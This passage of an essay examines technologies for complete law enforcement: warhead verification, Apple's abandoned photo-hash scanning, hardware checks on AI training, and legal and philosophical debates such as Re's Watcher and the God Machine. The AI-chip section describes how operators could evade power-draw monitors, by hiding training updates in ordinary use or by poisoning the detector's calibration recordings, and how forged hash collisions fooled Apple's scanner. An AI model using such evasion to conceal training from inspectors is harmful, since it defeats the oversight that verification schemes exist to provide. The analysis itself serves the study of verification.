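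2. In private, the owner prepares a set of detectors for each warhead. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the owner fills them with bubbles in a pattern that is the reverse of the warhead's neutron image.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and adds its image to the bubbles already there.

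Suppose each detector would collect 1,200 bubbles if nothing were in the way. The warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles at one spot and 800 at another, so the owner starts those detectors with 700 and 400. Both end up with about 1,200. The inspector sees the same total everywhere, apart from random noise, and could have predicted that before the inspection.

An owner with one genuine warhead and nine fakes could prepare nine sets of detectors to match the fakes and one to match the genuine warhead. The trick is certain to work only if the inspector happens to put the matching set behind the genuine warhead, a one in ten chance. Otherwise at least one object has the wrong detectors. If such a mismatch goes unnoticed a tenth of the time, the owner's chance of cheating successfully is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second, independent test would cut that to about 4 per cent.

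Philippe and colleagues used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover instead of warheads. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts varied no more than chance would predict. The detectors clearly revealed a reversed pattern and patterns with one steel cube too many or too few. Swapping one steel cube for an aluminium one was harder to detect. A matching object would produce a deviation as large as the swap did about 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors would want to repeat the test.

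The method protects secrets only if the owner follows the rules. A fake leaves a pattern in the bubbles that may reveal something about the design, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat. An honest owner could also leak secrets by preparing the detectors badly. But the inspector can't secretly start investigating something else, because the owner would have to prepare new detectors for any new comparison.

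Other physicists have tried different beams. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment in which inspectors could learn at most an upper limit on the object's mass and its mix of isotopes. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reports that after decades of research, nobody has fully worked out an optimal procedure.

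### Apple's list of forbidden photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos people uploaded to its iCloud storage, without learning anything about their other photos. A security review describes the system (Apple 2021).

The phone would reduce each photo to a short code, called a hash, that stays the same if someone crops or resizes the picture. It would compare the hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Neither the phone nor Apple could read the result at this stage. If an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches, Apple's servers could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos and nothing else. Apple would check these copies with a second kind of hash, and then a human reviewer would look at them before Apple closed the account and reported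 its owner to a child-safety organisation.

Apple tested the hash on 100 million innocent photographs and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. With a billion accounts, the chance of wrongly flagging even one would be less than one in a thousand.

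The threshold provides most of the protection against false matches. At the assumed rate, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, and the chance of 30 would be roughly 10⁻³³ if the errors were independent. But they might not be independent, because the hash is meant to give near-identical pictures the same code. If one innocent photo matched, 30 photos of the same scene might match too, and only the later checks would protect their owner.

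Apple's claimed error rate is far lower than those of the AI classifiers because its software has an easier task. The software only has to recognise copies of pictures already on the list, and it would miss every new picture. An enforcer looking for people who plan mass murder has no such list to check against.

Researchers soon found ways to fool the hash. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique by well-known security experts, reports that outsiders recovered an early version of it and published tools for making different pictures that produce the same code. *SoK* (2022), a review of scanning in encrypted systems, adds that some of these pairs looked nothing alike. The one-in-a-trillion figure covers only accidents and does not account for deliberate attacks like these. But to frame someone, an attacker would have had to learn codes from a secret list, plant more than 30 doctored pictures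 in the victim's account and get them past the second hash and the reviewer.

Many critics worried more about which images would be on the list than about the hash. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes the concern that governments could press Apple or its partners to add other images, perhaps to target particular communities. For instance, adding a photo that had circulated among protesters could identify everyone who had saved it.

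Apple had anticipated this and planned to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently. Every phone would carry the same list, and Apple would publish a code that let users confirm this and auditors check how the company had compiled the list. Reviewers would reject any match that didn't show abuse, and Apple promised to refuse government requests for additions.

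These safeguards would have made a secret change difficult, but users still couldn't see what was on the list. They could use the published code to check that everyone had the same list, but not that it contained only images of abuse. Two governments could also cooperate to add other images, and a law might force Apple to break its promise.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content could open the way to bulk surveillance, and that the system could create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit. An error rate of one in a trillion had not reassured people who feared the list would grow. Accuracy alone may therefore do little to reduce an enforcer's chilling effect if people don't trust whoever controls the list.

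### Checking AI chips without seeing the models

Governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI would face much the same problem as the warhead inspectors, since neither side would let the other examine its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller users would be left alone. Much of the hardware didn't exist at the time, but researchers have since tested several parts of it.

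One approach uses the electric current a chip draws, which varies with its work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip. Their software could tell with 97 per cent accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running a finished one or doing something else. They then disguised the training in four ways. The most successful disguise, which mixed small updates into ordinary use, cut detection to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in current that each update causes raised it to at least 98 per cent.

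*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned what the operator's declared, permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

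The method fails if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work. Adding 18 five-second recordings of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level hid one kind of training completely. The system then raised no alarms, so it appeared to be working. Kimpson didn't test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to evade the detector.

Whether an enforcer looks for forbidden acts or undeclared ones also affects how much freedom people have. If it has a list of forbidden acts, people may do anything that isn't on it. Kimpson's system treats anything undeclared as suspicious, and its alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time while the chip did ordinary calculations that had nothing to do with AI. A data centre can declare its work in advance, but most people couldn't declare everything they might want to do next week.

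Sealed hardware allows more detailed checks. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) loaded a private Google model and an outside group's secret test questions into a chip that encrypts its memory. Google didn't see the questions, and the evaluators saw the model's answers but not the numbers that make up the model. The pilot showed that such a test is possible, but it didn't show how often a dangerous model would pass.

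The evaluators still had to trust Google partly, because they couldn't inspect all of its code and Google's own services verified the hardware. The method is also hard to scale up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates sealed chips as better suited to checks on a single processor than to training runs that use thousands.

A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of that trust with mathematics. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. The auditor then chooses the test, and the developer has to prove what the committed model scored. This prevents the developer from swapping in a safer model or preparing for the questions. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than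 half a second. But the proof covers only the score, not how the developer trained the model. Proving every step of training is still impractical, since an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step for a much simpler network.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a whole data centre, though nobody has built the system yet. Devices on the centre's outside cables would send the inspector a hash of everything that went in or out. The inspector could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a separate facility that kept it confidential. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing this (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

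These systems differ in how easily an inspector could use them to look for something new.

| System | What the inspector receives | What stops the check from widening |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe (Kimpson) | A continuous record of the chip's current | Little, since the inspector could analyse the same record for other purposes |
| Sealed test (Trask and colleagues) | The model's answers | Both sides must approve the code before it runs |
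| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | One score and a proof of it | The developer must make a new proof for each test |
| Traffic hashes (Cankaya and colleagues) | Hashes, then the results of spot checks | The operator can see everything that goes to the inspector |

### Keeping the list short

The simplest protection against a growing list is to publish it, so that people can see and oppose any addition. Governments could easily publish a limit on the size of AI training runs, but nobody can publish a collection of abuse images, and a detailed list of dangerous genetic sequences might help someone start a plague.

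An enforcer with a secret list could still tell people what it had reported about them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype in which a sealed AI service can report suspected misuse to its provider, and the user can read the same report and the reason for it. If the service started reporting other kinds of conduct, users would find out. But this disclosure would also warn a real poisoner, who could then flee.

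Another protection is to divide control so that nobody can change the list or act on a match alone. Apple planned to require that each hash come from two countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This works only if the parties are independent. Under a singleton, they would all live under the same supreme power, with no foreign government to turn to.

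Hardware can make a secret change even harder. The bubble detectors, for example, have no program to alter. But few devices are so limited. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) examines how photo-matching software like Apple's could be used to watch people in the physical world. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models. A superintelligence would probably be better than any human at extracting unexpected information from a supposedly narrow sensor, and none of these prototypes has been used to restrain one.

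These measures mainly prevent secret changes. They wouldn't stop a legislature from openly adding offences to the list.

### Acts that are easier to specify than intentions

All these methods work best when someone can say in advance exactly what to look for, such as a copy of a certain picture or an object that differs from a certain warhead. Even then, what they detect may not be what matters. Kimpson's software raises the same alarm when a chip runs the training computations but discards every update, so no new model results. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove that a developer stayed below a limit on computing power without knowing whether that limit prevents the danger.

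Intentions are harder to check, since inspecting materials and equipment can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner who grows the same pathogen. A sealed AI judge might do better by reading their messages, watching their laboratories and reporting only the poisoner. The researcher's secrets would stay inside the machine, but it would still have access to them, and she would have to trust both the seal and the AI's judgment.

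Secrecy would also make the judge's mistakes harder to find. The researcher would need to see its evidence to defend herself if it wrongly reported her. If it wrongly cleared the poisoner, it would release nothing, so nobody outside would know to look for a mistake.

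## Legal arguments on whether complete enforcement shrinks or spreads the law

Engineers can build a monitor that checks only what lawmakers tell it to check, but they can't determine what lawmakers will ask for once checking costs almost nothing. Some legal scholars expect lawmakers to soften or repeal rules that would be unbearable if everyone had to obey them. Others expect lawmakers to pass many more rules because they could finally enforce them.

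The disagreement adds two terms to the earlier count of people's options. Under unchanged rules, perfect accuracy changes room by *a* − *t*, the permitted options people had been avoiding minus the violations they had been getting away with. If lawmakers then legalise *l* options and forbid *n* that used to be legal, the total change is

*a* − *t* + *l* − *n*.

In the invented society described earlier, room rose from 110 to 115 when lawmakers responded to a perfect enforcer by legalising 15 options. If they had instead legalised 5 and forbidden 20, room would have fallen to 85.

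### Why equal enforcement might soften the law

Many laws may survive because they rarely affect anyone with the power to change them. Suppose a drug offence carries a prison sentence, but police look for offenders on street corners and not in legislators' homes. A senator can then vote for the sentence without worrying about her own family.

In *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (2016), the law professor Richard Re quotes several scholars who think better detection would lead governments to revise laws or penalties. Jane Bambauer argues that if the police were as likely to catch a senator's daughter as anyone else, lawmakers would revisit irrational laws and unjust penalties. Eugene Volokh predicts that if speed cameras ticket many citizens under a bad speed limit, the city government will react. Paul Rosenzweig expects new technology to force governments either to reduce all punishments or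 to define wrongful conduct more narrowly.

The cost of prisons also gives a state reason to limit punishment. A state that catches 2 per cent of drug offenders and jails each of them for a year would need 50 times as many cells to jail every offender for that long. Unless drug use fell sharply, the state would have to shorten sentences, legalise some drugs or leave most of the offenders it caught unpunished.

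Truckers and baseball players got their rules changed after machines began enforcing them. But they were complaining about working hours and strike zones, and nobody thought worse of them for complaining.

### The Watcher

Re doubts that the criminal law would soften in the same way. He imagines a machine called the Watcher, which reports the perpetrator of almost every crime. He tells its history through a speech that one of its programmers gives in 2031.

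At first the Watcher reports only threats to national security and certain violent felonies, such as murder and rape. A week after it starts, a group of fraudsters flees the country with thousands of people's retirement savings. The Watcher could have caught them, so the authorities extend its reporting to all felonies that carry at least ten years in prison. Then people accused of minor crimes ask whether its records can clear them. Refusing seems wrong, and within months the Watcher is handling thousands of queries about minor crimes. Eventually it reports almost every kind of offence.

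The second expansion would be especially hard to oppose because it protects innocent people. Angela Lipps, who spent five months in jail after a false face match, would have had good reason to ask for such a check.

The Watcher's results go online within 72 hours, so everyone can see which offenders the police leave alone. Reformers expect this to force lawmakers either to punish the rich along with the poor or to repeal the laws. On its first day the machine identifies far more offenders than the police could arrest, and many citizens protest harsh sentences. But the offenders carry a public stigma, which makes them poor advocates for changing the law. Wealthy offenders ask prosecutors for mercy instead of campaigning for repeal. Employers and parents like finding out who uses drugs, and daily lists of proven offenders make the public more alarmed about crime.

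Opinion stays divided until crime begins to fall. The state can then punish a larger share of the remaining offenders, which removes much of the pressure for reform. The federal government spends more on drug treatment and spares most of the drug offenders detected in the first two years from prison, but it keeps or raises most penalties.

Lawmakers also pass new laws to suit the machine. They replace vague moral terms with definitions it can apply, so that murder requires a "premeditated intent to kill" instead of a "malicious heart". They make it a crime to interfere with the Watcher. They also create "warning sign" offences, which are harmless acts that sometimes come before harmful ones. For example, in some states anyone who takes ammunition more than a mile must first register the trip online. Honest gun owners can comply quickly, and the Watcher can report those who don't.

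When detection is nearly free, pettier rules start to look worthwhile. Suppose each late arrival at a meeting costs the other attendees $3 of their time. Nobody would propose a law against lateness if catching one latecomer cost $200, but a legislator might if it cost a fraction of a cent. A sensible legislator would also count the burden on people who now have to rush, but nothing requires this. In Re's story, legislators propose bans on lateness and on failing to brush one's teeth twice a day, and burglary penalties that change with each minute after sundown.

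Finally, the courts strike down laws against dissent and forbid arrests based only on predictions. The Supreme Court then hears the fictional case of *Hyde v. United States*, about a rule that makes it a crime to claim a certain tax deduction without eating enough vegetables. It decides that the government may use the Watcher only to enforce prohibitions "well-tailored to achieve a substantial governmental interest". Silly or intrusive laws can stay on the books, but the Watcher may not enforce them.

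Juries provide a second check. Because the Watcher has already settled most questions of fact, defence lawyers argue for mercy, and juries increasingly acquit people they know to be guilty when the sentence seems too harsh. Legislatures reduce some mandatory sentences to persuade juries to convict, so penalties become somewhat milder, though for a different reason than the optimists predicted.

The fraud, the court case, the order of events and the machine's error rates are all fictional, including the false positive rate below 1 per cent. Re also assumes that nothing else important changes, although a society able to build the Watcher would surely change in many other ways.

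In his conclusion, Re argues in his own voice that the promise of security would make perfect surveillance too attractive to refuse. He thinks stigma, public alarm and law-and-order politics would tend to preserve harsh laws, and cheap detection would tempt lawmakers to regulate private life. But he thinks courts could contain this, and he describes these outcomes as possible, not inevitable, results of foreseeable pressures.

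The story makes these pressures easy to imagine but can't show how strong they are. Another author could have the police arrest a senator's daughter in the first week and Congress repeal the drug laws a week later. The court ruling is probably the least certain step, since it depends on judges inventing a new doctrine, the government obeying them and the public taking their side.

Re's point about stigma helps explain why the truckers succeeded where the drug users he describes fail. Complete enforcement may soften laws whose violators can complain openly, but leave in place laws whose violators are too ashamed or despised to get them changed, even though those violators may need the change most.

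### How tolerated violations help to change the law

Some violations lead to better laws. Re mentions bans on alcohol and sodomy, which many societies later abandoned as senseless or wrong. While the bans were in force, people who broke them undetected suffered less from them, and the public could glimpse what life would be like without the bans. If a state had prevented every gay relationship, its citizens would have had fewer chances to learn that such relationships did no harm.

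Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, compares legal change to evolution. Mutations give a species variety, and the variants that suit their environment survive. In law, Custers argues, disobedience and lax enforcement provide the variety, and legislators and judges select from it. Most violations, like most mutations, are not improvements, but a legal system without any violations would adapt too slowly as society changed.

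Custers gives the example of blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and some later repealed. He also points to apartheid South Africa and the segregated United States, where the procedures for changing unjust laws were themselves unfair, and people had to disobey before anyone would negotiate with them.

These examples depend on different kinds of leniency. Blasphemers escaped punishment because the authorities chose not to pursue them, and officials could make the same choice even if a machine reported every blasphemous remark. People in a secret gay relationship were safe only as long as the authorities didn't know. In a town where most officials were hostile, the chance of finding a merciful one would be a poor substitute for secrecy. Civil disobedience is usually public, and protesters often expect punishment, so perfect detection wouldn't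 stop them, though a system that blocked the protest would.

A legislature can also find better rules without relying on lawbreakers. It can try a looser rule in one city, pass a law that expires unless renewed, or copy a neighbouring country's rule. These methods are safer, but they work only if someone in power already suspects that the existing rule is wrong.

Hartzog and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would apply them leniently. Suppose a legislature wants traffic to move at about 65 miles an hour and knows that police ignore small excesses, so it sets the limit at 60. A machine that enforces 60 exactly makes everyone drive more slowly than the legislature intended. The legislature could fix this by raising the limit, but it has thousands of other laws to revise, and often nobody wrote down how much leniency the drafters expected.

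Hartzog and colleagues propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep another stage slow and human. The stages are watching people, deciding whether they broke the law, and acting on the decision. In Modesto, California, red-light cameras watched drivers, but a police officer reviewed each case and rejected about 20 per cent. Iowa City went further and banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket in person.

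The officer in Modesto mainly rejected doubtful cases, such as those with blurred photographs. That reduces mistaken convictions but does much less to preserve tolerated violations, because a driver who clearly ran the light still gets a ticket. The Iowa City rule does preserve them, since officers can't be everywhere, but it also protects dangerous drivers. The theory doesn't specify how much inefficiency is enough. A superintelligent enforcer could leave a human reviewer with hardly any doubtful cases to reject, which would make the choice between the two approaches starker.

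Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents able to find and penalise even the smallest violations could crush resistance to unjust laws and obstruct lawful efforts to change them. For instance, if people challenging a ban on public meetings need months to prepare their court case, the agents could penalise them for meeting to plan it long before the case is heard.

Kolt also warns that complete enforcement would give unprecedented legal power to whoever controlled the agents. A company could tell them to ignore violations that suited its business while still enforcing the law fully against everyone else, and an authoritarian government could use them to stifle dissent.

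### Who benefits from patchy enforcement

When the Iowa senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, supporters of the ban argued that drivers deserved "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge the objection that, in practice, some people get a much better chance than others. They quote the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who writes that stereotyping by police is especially dangerous because officers have so much authority. Joh points out that officers often use a traffic violation as a pretext to stop a car and look for evidence of another crime. Automated traffic enforcement could remove that pretext and prevent many humiliating encounters between police and minority drivers.

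The single figure *t* does not show this inequality. An option that is safe for a banker smoking a drug at home may be dangerous for a teenager smoking the same drug on a street corner. So critics who praise the grey zone may be describing the freedom of people whom the police rarely bother.

But equal enforcement doesn't automatically help the people who now suffer most. Suppose 1,000 rich people and 1,000 poor people commit the same minor offence, which carries a $1,000 fine. The police catch 1 per cent of the rich offenders and 20 per cent of the poor.

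| Enforcement | Average fine per rich offender | Average fine per poor offender |
|---|---|---|
| Patchy, $1,000 fine | $10 | $200 |
| Complete, $1,000 fine | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Complete, $105 fine | $105 | $105 |

If the state catches everyone and keeps the old fine, poor offenders pay five times as much as before. If it lowers the fine to $105, it collects the same total as before and poor offenders pay about half as much as they did. Complete enforcement makes the system more equal either way, but poor offenders pay less only if lawmakers also reduce the penalty or repeal the rule.

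Better detection may not even make enforcement equal. In Re's story, the police can't at first arrest everyone the Watcher reports, so they focus on the most serious or least sympathetic offenders. With evidence against nearly everybody, they have more freedom than ever to choose whom to punish. Publishing the results makes their choices visible, but it also creates the stigma that makes repeal harder.

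The usual defence of patchy enforcement is therefore weak as an account of justice, but the attack on it doesn't show that complete enforcement would leave people freer. Officials could instead decide openly which violations to ignore. Custers suggests that they should normally enforce a rule but could depart from it if they explained why. The explanations would help others check whether officials treated similar people alike. If officials published a policy of ignoring small amounts of a drug, a teenager and a banker could both rely on it instead of hoping that no officer noticed them.

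### Telling each person the verdict in advance

Lawmakers usually have to choose between precise rules, which fit some people badly, and flexible standards, which people may not understand until a court rules against them. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expect AI to remove the need to choose by issuing "microdirectives". The legislature would set a general goal, such as safe and fast traffic, and a machine would turn it into a specific instruction for each person. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) quotes an example in which the machine gives one driver a limit of 51.2 miles an hour, based on the driver's twelve years of experience, the rain and the time of day. The limit updates as conditions change, and the driver never has to guess what a judge would consider reasonable.

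Such a system would give drivers much better advance notice of the speed limit, so they would have little reason to stay below it as a precaution. It could also give some people more freedom than a general rule does. On a road where the limit is now 50 for everyone, it might allow a skilled driver 58 and a beginner only 41. It could also adjust the limit for a driver on the way to hospital, if it knew about the emergency.

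However, people would have no choice about receiving the instructions, and an instruction can leave them fewer options than an answer to a question. A biologist who asks whether a procedure is lawful and hears "yes" is still free to do something else, but one who is ordered to use it has only one option. A speed limit falls between the two because it allows any slower speed that is safe. How much freedom microdirectives would leave depends on whether they set limits or prescribe specific actions.

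In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) fear that the law would grow without limit as machines added instructions for countless situations. Nobody could read all of it, and a defendant might be unable to examine the calculations behind the instruction he disobeyed. They also cite research, including Penney's own, which found that personalised legal threats from an authority can make people much less willing to speak or act freely. Even a correct instruction could therefore have a chilling effect if it showed how closely the sender was watching.

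The warnings can also become evidence. Gless and Silverman note in *Create Law or Facts?* that European Union rules require new cars to warn drowsy drivers and to carry event data recorders. German law gives the authorities access to some of the data cars store. After a crash, prosecutors might use an ignored warning to show that the driver knew of the danger. Better notice may therefore increase the penalty for a driver who ignores a warning because they think it is wrong.

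Günther worries that citizens who each have different instructions can't easily compare their treatment or object to it together. Two neighbours with the same speed limit can campaign against it, but if one must drive at 51.2 and the other at 47.6, neither knows whether the other has been treated better. Kolt similarly argues that rules which adapt in real time lack the generality and publicity that people expect of law. If they change fast enough, people may not know what the law is at any given moment.

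Günther also rejects perfect compliance as an ideal. He thinks people should be able to understand a rule, judge how it applies and decide to follow it, knowing that they could do otherwise. If machines took over all of this, people might lose the ability to judge whether the rules themselves were right. But he treats this as a matter of degree and finds it hard to object to devices that stop speeding or drunk driving, since preventing deaths matters more than practice at deciding whether to drive drunk.

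### Punishing an act and making it impossible

The legal scholar Christina Mulligan distinguishes two kinds of technology that could enforce the law completely. Perfect surveillance lets the authorities detect every violation, while perfect prevention makes violations impossible. Another legal scholar, Michael Rich, calls devices of the second kind "impossibility structures".

An alcohol interlock is a simple device for preventing drunk driving. The driver breathes into a sensor, and the engine won't start if it measures too much alcohol. Gless and Silverman report that Belgium, Poland and the Netherlands have imposed interlocks on convicted drunk drivers, and that the EU now requires new types of car to be designed so that an interlock can be fitted easily. According to Hartzog and colleagues, Rich thinks drunk driving is one of the easiest crimes to prevent this way because it requires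 a machine, the law defines it by a measurement, and it does severe harm.

Courts can cancel an unjust fine, but they can't restore a chance to act that a device wrongly blocked. Custers imagines a speed camera catching a driver whose wife is in labour. The driver can explain this to a judge and have the fine cancelled. If the car had prevented him from speeding, a judge could do nothing for the couple afterwards. Many legal systems allow a defence of necessity for people who break a law to avoid a greater harm, so a preventive device has to determine correctly, on the spot, whether that defence applies.

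Prevention also removes test cases. A person who breaks an unjust law and goes on trial can ask the court to strike it down. If a device prevents the violation, there is no defendant and perhaps no trial. Custers adds that people may not even know whom to sue if a private company built the device.

The legal scholar Timo Rademacher, whose work Custers cites, has considered whether a "right to violate the law" could limit such technology. He thinks the usual constitutional objections weaken as AI improves. For example, a court might reject a crude copyright filter because it also blocks lawful videos, but that reason disappears once the filter makes almost no mistakes. Anyone who still objects then has to explain why people should be able to post unlawful videos.

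Custers rejects a right for citizens to break rules, because rules would be pointless if people could decide for themselves which to follow. If any such right existed, he writes, it should belong to officials and let them decline to enforce a rule. Gless and Silverman say only that there is arguably a right to choose wrongdoing. That claim is easier to accept for jaywalking on an empty street than for an assault, which also affects the victim's freedom.

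These objections leave out an advantage of prevention. If a machine stops a man from throwing a punch, the state has less reason to punish him, and he need not get a criminal record. Some scholars therefore want accurate prediction to replace punishment wherever possible. Police would step in just before an assault and then let the person go. If nobody published the person's name, the public shaming in Re's story wouldn't occur either. But citizens would then know less about how many people had tried to break a law, and would have less evidence that it was too strict.

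Another danger is that preventive technology will change what people want from the law. *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* quotes Bernard Harcourt's concern that the apparent success of prediction has made theories of punishment that fit it, such as locking people up because they might be dangerous, seem more natural. If he is right, adopting a machine to stop crimes in progress could make lawmakers more willing to restrain people who have done nothing yet.

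### If the list is fixed and covers only catastrophic acts

Most arguments for tolerating violations fail when the forbidden act is releasing a plague. Society doesn't need anyone to release one to learn whether the ban is too strict. Drafters who know that a machine will enforce the ban completely can write it without assuming any leniency. Patchy enforcement wouldn't help the poor, who would die along with everyone else. Custers himself thinks society should choose which rules require unconditional compliance, and a ban on mass murder is an obvious candidate.

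The prediction that equal enforcement would lead to repeal also becomes irrelevant, since almost nobody wants such a ban repealed. But unequal enforcement remains a worry, because the states that control the enforcer could exempt their own weapons laboratories and gain even more power over states that had given up such weapons.

Keeping the list fixed would be difficult for the reasons Re describes. Suppose a system built to detect plagues records a murder. The victim's family would ask for the recording, and so might a man wrongly accused. The operators could avoid these requests by immediately deleting everything unrelated to plagues, as some privacy technology is designed to do. The murderer might then go free and the innocent man might go to prison, and voters would know that the machine could have prevented both.

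The number of forbidden acts could grow even if nobody added a catastrophe to the list. The enforcer has to stop people while they are still preparing a plague, so lawmakers might first forbid assembling a dangerous virus, then require permits for the equipment, and then require researchers to register when they move certain samples. Each of these would be a warning-sign offence like the ammunition rule. Lawmakers would also have to revise the definition of preparation as scientists discovered new ways to make dangerous organisms and safer ways to study them.

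The arguments for tolerating violations regain some force when applied to these precautionary rules. A rule about laboratory equipment can be too strict, and researchers may discover this only by working without it. The enforcer could allow supervised trials instead of tolerating secret violations. For example, one laboratory could try a simpler procedure with a harmless organism while the rule still applied everywhere else.

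Kolt's warning about resistance also still applies. An enforcer that anyone could switch off would be useless against plagues, so its list of forbidden acts would have to include attempts to disable it, as in Re's law against interfering with the Watcher. If a government later used the enforcer to persecute a minority, people who tried to shut it down would be committing a forbidden act. Independent courts could have the power to suspend it, but they would have to be sure that nobody was waiting to release a plague once it was suspended.

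## Philosophical arguments about freedom under an enforcer that seldom acts

Suppose an enforcer has a short, fixed list of forbidden acts and never makes a mistake. It almost never acts, because almost nobody tries anything on the list. Philosophers disagree about whether people would be any less free with this enforcer than without it. Much of their argument concerns an imaginary device called the God Machine.

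### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) sets its story in 2050. Scientists have learned to alter human embryos so that a worldwide network can read and control individual neurons. A self-improving computer, the God Machine, uses this network to monitor everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing.

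The machine does not prevent minor lies or infidelity. It acts only when someone intends to do something like murder and is certain to go through with it. It then changes the would-be murderer's mind, and he believes that his own revulsion at killing stopped him. People know that the machine exists, but nobody knows how often it intervenes. By 2050 it rarely needs to, because education and biomedical treatments have made people kinder and fairer.

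People in the story disagreed about whether the machine should also stop adultery and cheating in exams. The machine itself decided to prevent only acts that would send someone to prison, and the prisons closed. What it prevents therefore depends on the criminal law. In a country that jailed people for blasphemy, the same rule would lead the machine to change the minds of blasphemers.

Savulescu and Persson argue that most people in this world are as free as before. Someone who never decides to commit a grave crime makes every decision without interference. People who can't stand the idea of interference can take extra courses and therapy to rid themselves of evil desires, so that the machine won't need to intervene. Savulescu and Persson concede that would-be murderers lose some freedom and autonomy, but think sparing their victims matters more.

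Suppose 1,000 people a year would commit murder if nothing stopped them. A machine with a 10 per cent error rate stops 900 of them and misses 100. It also stops 100 people who weren't going to hurt anyone, so a tenth of its 1,000 interventions are mistakes. A machine with no errors stops all 1,000 would-be murderers and nobody else.

### The freedom to do wrong

The bioethicist John Harris had already objected to making people more moral by biomedical means. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he appealed to Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that the ability to do right is worthless without the freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), a later article on the God Machine, he added that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, rather than merely happening to do no evil.

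The usual reply is that nobody has a right to commit serious crime now. Savulescu and Persson write that "we are not free to commit serious crime even now," because the law forbids it. They admit that the machine goes further by making the crime impossible, but ordinary prevention sometimes does that too. A police officer who grabs the arm of a man with a knife takes away his ability to kill, and hardly anyone thinks the man has lost something valuable.

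Harris could answer that the officer stops one man on one occasion, while the machine makes the act impossible for everyone, forever. He also objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple's cruelty to their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

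Greater accuracy reduces the freedom Harris wants to protect. A person who decides to commit murder has a one in ten chance of succeeding if the machine has a 10 per cent error rate, and no chance if it makes no errors. Harris could prefer the less accurate machine on these grounds only if he thought that keeping this chance open was worth 100 murders a year, which seems very hard to defend. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's warning that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom". Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, likewise thinks critics still have to explain why the freedom to fall matters more than people behaving morally.

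The objection is stronger against some enforcers than others, because the freedom to fall could mean the freedom to choose wrongly or the freedom to act on that choice. Yudkowsky's sysop removes only the freedom to act. The man whose laser it blocks still made the choice, and his neighbours can still blame him for it. The God Machine reverses the choice, and in Persson and Savulescu's 2016 version it may step in when someone is about to decide. If moral choice is what matters, an enforcer that blocks actions is better than one that changes minds.

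Even blocking has some effect on moral life if everybody knows about it. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that people now deserve praise for refraining from grossly immoral acts because they know they could have done otherwise. The God Machine would remove that option, and people would know it. The change is probably small, since few people expect praise for not committing murder, and people would still have to choose whether to be honest, generous or faithful.

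### An intervener that stays idle

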